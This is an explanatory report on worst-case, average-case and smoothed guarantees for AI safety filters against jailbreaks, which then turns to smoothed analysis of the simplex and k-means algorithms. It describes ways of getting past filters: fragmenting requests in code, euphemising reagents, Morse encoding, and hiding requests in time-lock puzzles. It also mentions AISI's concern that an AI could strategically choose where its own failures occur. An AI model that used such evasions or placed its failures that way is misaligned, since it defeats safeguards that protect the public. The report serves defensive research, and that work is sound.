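# Guarantees between worst case and average case for AI safety filters

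## What a safety filter does and what a guarantee about it says

A safety filter is a classifier that reads a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, and decides whether to block it. Companies that run large language models use these filters mainly to withhold help with weapons and cyberattacks. Filters make mistakes, and some users look for them. A prompt that gets a harmful answer past the safeguards is usually called a jailbreak. People who depend on a filter therefore want a guarantee, which is a stated limit on how often, or under what conditions, the filter fails. A limit that covers every possible attack is usually unattainable, and for some models, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter on prompts can exist. A good average score is much easier to get, but it gives poor protection against someone who searches for the filter's mistakes. Some guarantees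 fall between these two, letting the attacker choose freely but making the outcome then depend partly on chance.

Control engineers use "safety filter" to mean a different device, which this report does not cover. It sits between a controller and a machine and corrects commands that would take the machine into a dangerous state. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) introduces one common way of building it, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes its use on an F-16.

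### Where the filter sits

The simplest places for a filter are in front of the model, where it reads the request, and behind it, where it reads the answer. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers used both. The "constitution" is a written list of what to allow and what to block. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

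Input filters and output filters each miss some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a harmful question into fragments across a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, so that the input filter did not flag it. Others had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavorings, which made the answer look harmless on its own. To address both attacks, the paper introduces an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. Red-teamers, who attack a system on the developer's behalf, found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the older pair of filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, though two jailbreaks are a small number to base a comparison on.

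A filter can also use the model's internal state. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and Google DeepMind drew on the results when it put misuse probes into Gemini.

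Real systems combine these parts. In the final design of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores then determines the decision. The whole system is still a function from an input to a yes-or-no decision, which is all the mathematics requires.

### Score, threshold and the price of errors

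Write $x$ for whatever the filter reads: a request, an answer, or both. The filter computes a score $s(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$f(x) = 1 \text{ (block) if } s(x) > \tau, \qquad f(x) = 0 \text{ (allow) otherwise.}$$

A miss is a harmful input that the filter allows. A false alarm is a harmless input that it blocks. Lowering $\tau$ gives fewer misses and more false alarms, so somebody has to decide how much each kind of error matters.

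Cunningham and colleagues calibrated most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of a month's production traffic. That is 500 refusals per million requests, compared with 3,800 at an earlier system's rate of 0.38%. Kramár and colleagues chose the $\tau$ that minimised a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One percentage point of false alarms in ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of misses.

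When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it instead set its cybersecurity filters to block many requests that it knew were probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". In biology, the company blocked almost everything at launch, because a miss might help someone make a biological weapon, while a false alarm only meant that a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August a retrained filter had reduced diversions to the less capable model by about 85%. Raising $\tau$ on the old filter would also have reduced them, but it would have caused more misses. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires changing $s$ itself, which retraining does.

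### Three guarantees for one filter

The miss region $M$ is the set of harmful inputs that the filter lets through. It depends partly on which inputs the policy counts as harmful. Anthropic, for instance, wants Fable 5's filters to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and does not count finding easier flaws as a serious harm. $M$ can therefore shrink when a competitor releases a better model, even if the filter stays the same.

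The base distribution, $D$, is the reference distribution of inputs on which someone measures the filter's average error. For misses it is a distribution over harmful inputs. An average-case guarantee then has the form

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,x \in M\,] \le \varepsilon.$$

In words: if a harmful input arrives at random from $D$, it gets through with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Nobody is choosing the input.

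A worst-case guarantee names a set $K$ of inputs and makes a statement about each of them:

$$\text{for every } x \in K: \quad x \notin M.$$

The worst-case error does not depend on how the attacker found $x$, how long the search took or how much the attacker knew about the filter. A filter without randomness always makes the same decision on the same input, so its error on that input is either 0 or 1, and a single input in $K$ that the filter gets wrong makes the worst-case error 1.

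A smoothed guarantee puts a "for every" in front of an average:

$$\max_{x \in K} \; \Pr_{z}[\,x + z \in M\,] \le \varepsilon.$$

The attacker picks the worst $x$ with full knowledge of the filter. Then a small random change $z$, which the attacker does not control, alters the input. Whatever the attacker picked, the chance of a miss is at most $\varepsilon$. For an image, $x + z$ adds numbers to pixels, but for text the plus sign has to stand for something else, such as random misspellings or swapped words. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, by Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng, introduced this form by taking the maximum over inputs of an algorithm's expected running time under slight random perturbation.

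The guarantee depends on the attacker picking $x$ before learning $z$. An attacker who learns $z$ first can choose $x$ to cancel the noise exactly, and the guarantee is then no better than the worst-case one. The randomness must therefore be something the attacker can neither control nor predict.

It helps to write all this once more with distributions in place of points. Let the attacker choose any distribution $Q$ from a permitted family $\mathcal{Q}$:

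$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \Pr_{x \sim Q}[\,x \in M\,] \le \varepsilon.$$

The guarantee is average-case if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only $D$, and worst-case if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution on $K$, including those that put all their weight on one point. Smoothed guarantees come from families in between, such as all distributions of the form "a chosen point plus noise". It is hard to find a family small enough for someone to prove a useful bound and large enough to include what attackers really do.

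Every such guarantee depends on a perturbation model, which is the set or distribution of input changes that the guarantee covers. "Any change of up to three characters" is a worst-case perturbation model, and "each character changes with probability 5%" is a smoothed one. The guarantee places no limit on how the filter behaves under changes outside the model.

Most published test results are average-case measurements. The attack success rate, for example, is the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer past the safeguards. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on the distribution of harmful prompts, the criterion for success and the conditions the attackers work under. The rate also depends on how the testers count, because a prompt that fails on one try may succeed at least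 once in fifty. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the model and its filter stay the same.

A filter's average error is defined only for a named distribution $D$, and it can change greatly with $D$. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short attack prompts, and 42.5% once a language model had rewritten such prompts as stories. Their simplest linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks placed inside very long stretches of code.

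Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system of Cunningham and colleagues and found one serious jailbreak, which got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in substantial detail. The system's average performance on those attempts was excellent, but the one jailbreak disproves the worst-case claim that it withstood all of them.

### A toy filter

Suppose one number $x$ between 0 and 1 describes each harmful request, and the base distribution is uniform, so every value of $x$ is equally likely. The filter gives a score of 0.9 everywhere except between 0.500 and 0.501, where a gap in its training data leaves the score at 0.2. The threshold is 0.5, so the filter blocks every request except those in this interval, which is the miss region.

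The average error is the width of the gap, 0.001. The worst-case error over the whole line is 1, because an attacker who sends $x = 0.5005$ always gets past the filter.

For the smoothed error, let noise move the attacker's number by up to 0.05 in either direction, all shifts being equally likely. The attacker's best choice is still to aim at the gap. But the number now lands somewhere in a window 0.1 wide, of which the gap takes up 0.001, so the chance of a miss is 0.001/0.1, or 1%. Gaussian noise with a noise level (standard deviation) of $\sigma = 0.05$ gives nearly the same answer, 0.8%. The width of the window decides where the smoothed error falls between the other two:

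| Width of the noise window | Chance of a miss at the attacker's best choice |
|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 (the whole line) | 0.1% |

The shape of the miss region matters as well as its size. If the gap is split into a hundred slivers, each 0.00001 wide and spread evenly along the line, the average error is still 0.1% and the worst-case error is still 1. But a window of width 0.1 now always covers ten slivers, so the smoothed error drops from 1% to 0.1%. Smoothing helps most when bad inputs are isolated from one another like this, which is the case that *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) singles out.

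Suppose instead that the filter misses everything from 0.9 to 1.0, and that the base distribution is changed so that only 0.1% of requests fall there. The average error is again 0.1%. But if an attacker aims at 0.95, the noise never moves the request out of the miss region, so the smoothed error is 100%. The linear probe that failed on very long prompts has roughly this defect, because its misses fill a whole region where few requests from a base distribution of short prompts would fall.

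A low average error therefore does not guarantee a low smoothed error, and the problem gets worse as inputs contain more numbers. If each input is a single number, a window of width 0.1 covers a tenth of the base distribution. With ten such numbers per input, a window of that width in each covers one part in ten billion, and a filter could fail on all of it without visibly changing its average error. Spielman and Teng's paper makes the general point for Gaussian noise, which falls in a region that holds an exponentially small fraction of the average-case probability.

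### The attacker's noise and the defender's noise

The formula for the smoothed guarantee does not specify where $z$ comes from. The two possible sources lead to guarantees of quite different standing.

The noise may already be in the attacker's input, because the attack has to pass through a camera, a translation or somebody else's wording, which the attacker cannot control precisely. An output filter is a more natural example. It checks text from a model that picks its words partly at random, so the attacker can steer that text but not dictate it. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts repeatedly and found that the success rates of individual prompts were spread much more widely when they turned up the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness. In all these cases the noise is an assumption about the world. If it holds, the guarantee applies to the filter without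 any changes. If the attacker can type an exact string and the filter receives exactly that string, the noise is zero and the top row of the table applies.

Alternatively, the defender can add the noise after the input arrives. This requires only that the attacker cannot predict the random draws, with no assumption about the attacker's aim. In the toy example, the defender could make many noisy copies of each request, run the filter on all of them and take the majority decision. Even for a request in the exact middle of the gap, 99% of the copies land outside it, where the filter blocks them, so the majority vote blocks the request and closes the gap. With Gaussian noise, the defender can also get a certificate for the vote, which is a proof for one input that no change within a stated budget alters the decision.

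However, the guarantee now applies to a different filter. The vote closes any gap narrower than half the noise window, whether or not the filter was wrong there. Suppose the requests between 0.500 and 0.501 had been harmless and rightly allowed, such as a student's question about how a famous data breach happened, with requests for help with a new breach on both sides. The vote would block the harmless requests too. More noise closes wider gaps and erases more of the fine distinctions that keep false alarms down, and in cybersecurity and biology, making those distinctions is most of the filter's purpose.

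## Why worst-case and average-case guarantees both fall short

### Guarantees over all strings and over a few

In the broadest worst-case guarantee, $K$ contains every string that anyone could send, so a single harmful string that gets through refutes the guarantee. A filter can meet this standard by blocking everything, so the guarantee is useful only with a limit on false alarms.

Filters can meet the standard for some tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways to stop a model from leaking secret values. A filter that checked each answer against the list of secrets leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The list is finite, so a program can check it exactly, although a plain comparison catches a secret only as written and would miss one spelled backwards. Nobody can write such a list for help with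 weapons or cyberattacks, because that help can take any number of forms.

The usual response is to shrink $K$ to a small neighbourhood of one input. Suppose a filter blocks a harmful request of 200 characters, and someone proves that replacing any three characters never gets it through. With 95 printable characters, the proof covers about 1.1 trillion strings. But there are more than $10^{395}$ strings of that length, and an attacker who rewords the request, translates it or puts a sentence in front of it will almost always produce a string the proof doesn't cover.

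Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made this complaint about research on image classifiers. Nearly every defence paper they surveyed handed the attacker a randomly drawn image and allowed only a small change to it. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no compelling example. Spammers compose their images from scratch, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The score that those papers reported was not a full worst-case guarantee either. For a filter, it would be

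$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,\text{some } x' \text{ within distance } r \text{ of } x \text{ lies in } M\,],$$

which takes the worst case over the small change but an average over the starting point. An attacker who also chooses the starting point can do much better than this number suggests.

Widening the neighbourhood creates a different problem, described in *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by the computer scientist Greg Gluch. An attacker who may change an image without limit can repaint the stop sign as a yield sign, and then "stop sign" is no longer the right answer. The natural set to defend is all inputs that mean the same thing as the original, but nobody has a formal definition of "the same thing".

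### Filters much faster than the model they guard

Another option is to define $K$ as the set of all prompts that make the model produce a harmful answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can block all of these prompts without also blocking innocent ones. Developers want fast filters because a filter as large as the model would add a lot of cost and delay. And if a developer had a trustworthy filter as capable as the model, they could use it in place of the model.

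The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that takes little work to create but a set number of steps to open, and the steps must be done in sequence, so extra processors do not help. The original candidate, from 1996, relies on repeatedly squaring a number modulo the product of two secret primes. Nobody has proved that such puzzles exist, but cryptographers routinely make assumptions of this kind. The 2026 version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

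Let $G$ be a distribution of innocent prompts, varied enough that nobody could list them all, and let $Q$ be the attacker's distribution. The theorem is that for any such $G$ there are a model and a $Q$ with two properties. Prompts from $Q$ lead the model to harmful answers, and every sufficiently fast filter $f$ satisfies

$$\Big|\Pr_{x \sim Q}[f(x) = 1] - \Pr_{x \sim G}[f(x) = 1]\Big| \le \delta,$$

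where $\delta$ becomes very small as the puzzle's keys get longer. The filter therefore blocks attacks and innocent prompts at almost the same rate. If it blocks 0.1% of innocent prompts, it blocks at most $0.1\% + \delta$ of the attacks. To block half of the attacks it must block about half of the innocent prompts, which is no better than tossing a coin.

In the proof, the attacker hides the request in randomness. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to make its choices, and the attacker replaces those bits with a locked message. Anyone without the time to open the message can't distinguish it from random bits, so they can't distinguish the resulting prompts from innocent ones either. If a fast filter could tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it could also tell locked messages from random bits, which contradicts the assumption about puzzles. The model has enough time to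 open the message, so it does so and carries out the request inside.

This applies to every fast filter, including one that votes over many noisy copies, as long as the whole vote is fast enough. Adding noise therefore cannot produce a guarantee that covers all harmful prompts for all models.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof requires a model that solves puzzles and follows the instructions inside them. Marinov and Fitzgerald explain that every honest model has an altered version that fast filters cannot protect, but that it does not follow that a given deployed model is open to jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues correctly stress that the attacker and the model need not share a secret key, so any user can trigger the behaviour. However, someone must still have added the puzzle-solving routine to the model, or training must have produced it. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That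 AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as holding for any filter-based system, which is broader than the formal statement. The theorem shows that hard cases exist but leaves open whether typical cases are hard.

The theorem also requires a large gap in speed between the filter and the model. If the model takes $t$ steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about $t^{\beta}$ steps, for some constant $\beta$ between 0 and 1. For example, with $\beta = 1/2$, a model that takes a trillion steps would defeat filters limited to under a million. A filter that takes a tenth as many steps as its model is well outside this range. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety must use at least as much computation as capability, but their theorem about prompt filters does not prove this.

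The theorem concerns filters that do not look inside the model, so it does not apply to probes, which read the model's activations. In the proof's construction, the hidden request has to appear somewhere in the model's computation once the model has unlocked it, and a probe might detect it there.

A separate theorem covers filters on a model's answers. For every model, there are an altered model and a measure of harm such that no efficient output filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter takes longer to run than the model. The measure represents what happens in the world after someone uses the answer, and evaluating it may take far more computation than the filter has. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. They also concede that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Many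 of the answers that developers most want to block are closer to that easy case. For example, an expert can usually recognise working instructions for a weapon.

Ball and colleagues defend the contrived model by pointing to precedents in cryptography, where weaknesses that looked artificial later led to real exploits. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people regarded as a theoretical edge case until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't show how often weaknesses that look artificial are exploited.

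The experiments in the 2026 version are closer to practice. Ball and colleagues tested two small open filters from 2024 on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts as written and between 66% and 88% after simple encodings such as Morse code. ShieldGemma let through 79% as written and between 78% and 92% encoded. These results show that attackers can exploit a gap in ability between filter and model without real cryptography. They are not the hard cases of the theorem, though, because a somewhat stronger filter could decode Morse.

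### A statistical argument about the model itself

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue in *Mission Impossible* that jailbreaks are unpreventable "under reasonable assumptions". Their conclusion sounds similar, but their argument uses no cryptography and involves no filter. They divide each prompt into a concept, such as making a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query.

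The argument depends on three assumptions. First, a prompt's concept determines which answers are possible, and its wording only changes their probabilities. Second, safety training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. Third, the attacker can find wordings that move the model's distribution over answers a distance $\rho$ towards the harmful ones. A jailbreak occurs when the total probability of harmful answers reaches a small threshold $p$.

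The last assumption does most of the work. Suppose that distance means total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the plain request produces harmful answers with probability $h$, the attacker succeeds whenever

$$h + \rho \ge p.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $\rho = 1\%$, the attacker succeeds against every model, however well trained. But this result nearly assumes its conclusion, because an attacker who can always add one percentage point of harmful answers can always reach one percent.

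The theorem itself is more general. It considers a model drawn at random from those that training might produce, and gives a lower bound on the probability that the attacker can jailbreak it:

$$1 - \gamma_s\,(1 - \Phi(a_\rho)).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $a_\rho$ increases with the attacker's reach and the number of harmful answers available. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how densely training has concentrated the models in the region too safe for the attacker to reach. If $\Phi(a_\rho) = 0.99$, the bound is 99% for $\gamma_s = 1$, 50% for $\gamma_s = 50$, and zero for $\gamma_s = 100$, at which point the theorem no longer guarantees the attacker anything. Applying the theorem to a real model would require estimating both $\rho$ and $\gamma_s$.

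Even where the bound applies, it leaves a lot of room for improvement. Su and colleagues used their analysis to modify a standard method of safety training, and the average attack success rate on the HarmBench test set fell from 42% to 37%. A filter could lower it further, since an attack that pushes the model toward harmful answers still has to get past the filter.

The cryptographic argument seems more solid than the statistical one because it derives the attacker's success from an assumption about puzzles that people have studied for decades. However, it uses a specially built model. The statistical argument is about models more like the ones people use, but it assumes much of the attacker's power instead of deriving it.

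### One miss in a million

Average-case guarantees avoid these barriers, because anyone with enough samples from $D$ can estimate a filter's average error. But they don't apply when someone chooses inputs other than by sampling from $D$.

Suppose a filter without randomness misses one harmful request in a million, measured on requests drawn from $D$. An attacker who knows nothing about the filter draws requests from the same distribution and submits them one after another. After a million attempts, the chance of at least one miss is

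$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

If one request gets through, the attacker can send it again and the filter will let it through again. If the attacker posts the text online and a million people each send it once, the filter misses a million requests, when its average error would have led its owner to expect one miss. Including the million requests the attacker sent during the search, about half of the two million requests got through.

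The measured error rate was correct throughout, but it applied to requests drawn from $D$, and after the first success the requests no longer came from $D$. A better filter makes the search longer but doesn't stop attackers from reusing a request that worked. An attacker who learns from the filter's earlier decisions may also need far fewer than a million attempts.

The defender can block a text that gets past the filter once it is discovered, but this removes only one of the strings the filter misses, and the attacker can try a close variant. *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the question of how much extra data, or how large a change to the model, would provably rule out a bad string found after deployment. The institute knew of no earlier work on this question.

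Retraining on past attacks is also weak against attackers who adapt to the filter. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model (here, the filter) produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender therefore has a large advantage when the attacker moves first, because it can collect samples from that distribution and train on them. Once the procedure depends on the filter, each new version of the filter changes what the attacker sends, so there is no fixed distribution to sample.

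In a 2025 post about its plans for alignment research, AISI pointed out that results from learning theory typically guarantee that a system behaves well in all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. The standard theory treats those failures as randomly distributed according to the data, but in the worst case for safety, something chooses where they occur. AISI was concerned that an advanced AI model might control its own failures strategically. A person who finds one input that a filter misses can create the same problem by reusing it, which takes much less sophistication. AISI also includes human attackers in its problem list, where it notes that average-case arguments give little assurance if someone can force a model into rare but unsafe states.

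If the toy filter used fresh randomness on every attempt, a past success would not carry over. With a noise window of 0.1, sending the same number again would have the same 1% chance of succeeding. This is the appeal of a guarantee between worst case and average case, but not every such guarantee is worth having.

### What a useful intermediate guarantee needs

The bound on the chance of a miss must be below 1 at realistic settings, but it can easily exceed 1. If the average error is one in a million and an attacker can make some requests ten million times as likely as they are under $D$, multiplying the two gives a bound of 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Realistic settings must also keep the rate of false alarms tolerable, since a 1% bound on misses is of little use if the filter blocks half of ordinary traffic.

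Someone must be able to check the assumption behind the bound. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a defence from 2020 that assumes the attacker can send any input. The defence considers a fixed class of rules for labelling inputs, and declines to answer when two rules that fit its training data disagree about the new input. If the true rule belongs to the class, every answer it gives is correct. For harmful requests, though, it is hard to see how anyone could establish that the true rule belongs to the class, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. An assumption such as "attackers change at most three characters" is much cruder, but a developer can compare it with logs of real attacks and find out that it is false.

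A guarantee must also hold against an attacker who adapts. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be less robust than their designers had reported. The guarantee should therefore cover an attacker who knows the filter in full, chooses inputs after the defender has fixed it, learns from every earlier decision and reuses whatever worked. The only thing this attacker should not know is the outcome of future random draws.

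## Smoothed analysis of algorithms, which adds random noise to the worst input

Smoothed analysis began as an explanation of running times. Its first subject was the simplex method for linear programming, which means maximising a linear quantity such as profit under linear limits such as the hours and materials available:

$$\text{maximise } c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b.$$

Here $x$ lists $d$ quantities to choose, $c$ gives the value of each, and the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ describe $n$ limits. The choices that satisfy every limit form a polyhedron, a solid with flat sides. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves along the polyhedron's edges from corner to corner. Each step improves the objective, and the method stops when no neighbouring corner is better. When several neighbouring corners are better, a pivot rule determines which one comes next.

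Users of the simplex method found that the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Yet in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs on which the method takes exponentially many steps, and other researchers later did the same for almost every major pivot rule. In November 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, showing that on some polyhedra even the shortest route between two corners has more steps than any polynomial in $n$ and $d$ allows. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes this and other results in the field. No pivot rule can therefore be fast on every input if the method visits only exact corners. However, the smallest of these polyhedra has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, according to Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, so no user will encounter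 one.

Other algorithms have had good worst-case guarantees since 1979, but such guarantees don't ensure speed in practice. The first of these algorithms, the ellipsoid method, usually takes about as long as its worst-case bound allows, and *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) describes it as much slower in practice than simplex. In the 1970s and 1980s, several mathematicians used average-case analysis to prove that simplex is fast on random programs. But a matrix of independent random numbers has special properties that a factory's planning problem lacks, so the proofs gave little evidence about simplex's speed on the programs people actually solve.

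### A maximum over averages

Write $u$ for all the numbers in $A$ and $b$, and $R(u)$ for the number of steps the algorithm takes on them. Let $g$ be a list of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The smoothed complexity at noise level $\sigma$ is

$$\max_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\,R(u + \sigma g)\,\big].$$

An adversary picks the worst linear program, noise then alters every number in it, and the expectation averages over the noise. The definition must also fix a scale, or the adversary could multiply every number by a million and make the noise negligible. The usual convention limits each row of $(A, b)$ to length at most 1.

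As $\sigma$ goes to 0, the noise disappears and the formula becomes $\max_u R(u)$, the worst case. As $\sigma$ grows, the noise becomes much larger than $u$, so every choice of $u$ leads to nearly the same random program and the formula approaches the average case. This change happens at fairly small values of $\sigma$. The noise in a row of $d$ entries has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so with 100 variables and $\sigma = 0.1$ it is already as large as the original row. The interesting values of $\sigma$ are much smaller, where the noise affects only the later digits of each number.

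An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if the formula is at most some polynomial in $n$, $d$ and $1/\sigma$. Because this bounds the average running time, the chance that the running time exceeds the bound a hundredfold is at most 1%, whatever program the adversary picks. The name comes from a picture in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. If one plots running time against input and blurs the plot with a small Gaussian, the smoothed complexity is the height of the highest peak that remains.

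### Twenty years of better bounds

Spielman and Teng proved in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* that one version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity. This version uses the shadow vertex rule, which takes two objectives and projects the polyhedron of feasible solutions onto the plane they span. The projection is a polygon called the shadow. The method walks along the shadow's boundary from the best point for one objective to the best point for the other, so the number of corners on the shadow limits the number of steps.

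Their bound on the shadow was moderate, but the full algorithm had to apply it at a much lower noise level, roughly $\sigma^5$ divided by high powers of $n$ and $d$. The total came to about

$$\sigma^{-30}\, d^{55}\, n^{86}$$

steps. Deshpande and Spielman, then Vershynin, then Dadush and Huiberts, and then Huiberts, Lee and Zhang improved the result. The current record is due to Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, whose table of shadow bounds gives these leading terms:

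| Year | Proved by | Corners on the shadow | Growth of the bound when noise falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Spielman and Teng | $\sigma^{-6} d^3 n$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 2005 | Deshpande and Spielman | $\sigma^{-2} d\, n^2 \log n$ | 10,000 |
| 2009 | Vershynin | $\sigma^{-4} d^3$ | $10^{8}$ |
| 2018 | Dadush and Huiberts | $\sigma^{-2} d^2 \sqrt{\log n}$ | 10,000 |
| 2023 | Huiberts, Lee and Zhang | $\sigma^{-3/2} d^{13/4} \log^{7/4} n$ | 1,000 |
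| 2025 | Bach and Huiberts | $\sigma^{-1/2} d^{11/4} \log^{7/4} n$ | 10 |

Vershynin's bound had a worse exponent on $\sigma$ than the previous bound, but it grew only with the logarithm of $n$, the number of constraints, which matters when there are many more constraints than variables.

Earlier proofs fixed both objectives in advance and relied on noise in the data to keep the shadow plane from lining up badly with the polyhedron. Bach and Huiberts made the last improvement by letting the algorithm choose one objective at random, which makes such an alignment unlikely even without noise in the data. Their bound for the whole algorithm, $\sigma^{-1/2} d^{11/4} \log(n)^{7/4}$, has the same leading term as their shadow bound.

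They also proved a lower bound of $\sigma^{-1/2} d^{1/2} \ln(4/\sigma)^{-1/4}$, up to a constant. It applies to every simplex method, because it bounds the length of the shortest route between corners. The exponent $-1/2$ on $\sigma$ is therefore the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. The upper and lower bounds match only in their dependence on $\sigma$, and the example used to prove the lower bound has $(4/\sigma)^d$ limits, which is about $10^{460}$ for 100 variables and $\sigma = 10^{-4}$.

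For a program with 100 variables, 1,000 limits and the same noise, the 2004 bound is $10^{488}$ steps and the 2025 bound is about a billion, leaving out constant factors. Experience suggests that a real solver would need closer to a thousand steps, so even the 2025 bound doesn't predict running times.

### Bad inputs form thin sets

The shadow's geometry roughly explains why noise helps. The turns at a convex polygon's corners add up to 360 degrees, so few of them can be large, and if the perimeter is limited, few edges can be long. A shadow with a trillion corners must therefore consist almost entirely of tiny edges that meet at tiny turns. This requires very precise coincidences among the numbers in $A$ and $b$, which noise destroys.

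The basic calculation concerns a single coincidence. Suppose things go wrong only when the input lies within a distance $h$ of some flat surface. Only the noise at right angles to the surface matters, and its density is never more than about $0.4/\sigma$. The bad strip is $2h$ wide, so

$$\Pr[\text{input lands within } h \text{ of the surface}] \;\le\; 0.8\,\frac{h}{\sigma}.$$

The toy filter's miss rate of 0.8% under Gaussian noise came from the same formula, with $h = 0.0005$ and $\sigma = 0.05$.

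If the bad inputs instead fill a small ball of radius $h$ in $d$ dimensions, the chance is at most $(h/\sigma)^d$. With $h/\sigma = 0.1$ and ten dimensions, this limit is one in ten billion, while the limit for the strip is 8% in any number of dimensions. Extra dimensions therefore lower the limit when the bad inputs surround isolated points, but not when they form a sheet.

In most smoothed analyses, the coincidence to avoid is a nearly singular matrix, according to *Well-Conditioned Oblivious Perturbations in Linear Space* (2026). A matrix is singular when its rows are not independent, for example when two limits have parallel boundaries. If the boundaries are almost parallel, the point where they cross moves a long way when either tilts slightly. In an interview in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman repeated Teng's image of the bad programs as so delicate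 that nobody could build one while wearing boxing gloves.

People asked Spielman early on whether they could solve linear programs faster by adding noise first. He said no, because a small perturbation changes the answer a lot on the bad programs. Anyone who adds noise on purpose has to check that the answer to the altered problem is still acceptable for the original.

### A second success: k-means

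The k-means method sorts $n$ data points into $k$ clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. On real data it often stops after fewer than $n$ rounds, but in the worst case it takes exponentially many, even for points in a plane. Arthur, Manthey and Röglin (2009) proved in *k-Means has Polynomial Smoothed Complexity* that if Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the points, the expected number of rounds is at most polynomial in $n$ and $1/\sigma$.

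The proof tracks the sum of squared distances from points to their centres, which falls in every round. When a point switches clusters, the sum falls by twice the distance between the two centres times the point's distance from the boundary halfway between them. If the centres are 0.5 apart and the point is 0.01 from the boundary, the sum falls by 0.01. The algorithm can therefore run for many rounds only if the switching points keep lying almost exactly on a boundary or the centres nearly coincide, and noise makes both unlikely.

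The boundaries depend on the data, and there may be as many as $n^{3kd}$ clusterings, so adding up a small probability of failure over all of them gives a total too large to be useful. Arthur and colleagues grouped the rounds into rough descriptions called transition blueprints, so that the rounds in each group either all make good progress or all fail to. This left few enough cases for the total to be useful.

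The resulting bound is of order

$$\frac{n^{34}\, k^{34}\, d^{8} \log^4 n}{\sigma^{6}}.$$

For 1,000 points in a plane, ten clusters and $\sigma = 0.1$, this comes to about $10^{148}$ rounds. Arthur and colleagues did not try to reduce the exponents and said they are too large to match practice. The theorem establishes that the number of rounds grows at most polynomially. Similar results exist for other methods, including a popular way of shortening delivery routes by swapping pairs of roads, which *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* lists among the successes of smoothed analysis.

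The theorem requires the adversary to place the original points in a cube of side 1. Without that limit, the adversary could put them so far apart that the noise hardly mattered.

### Problems that noise doesn't make easy

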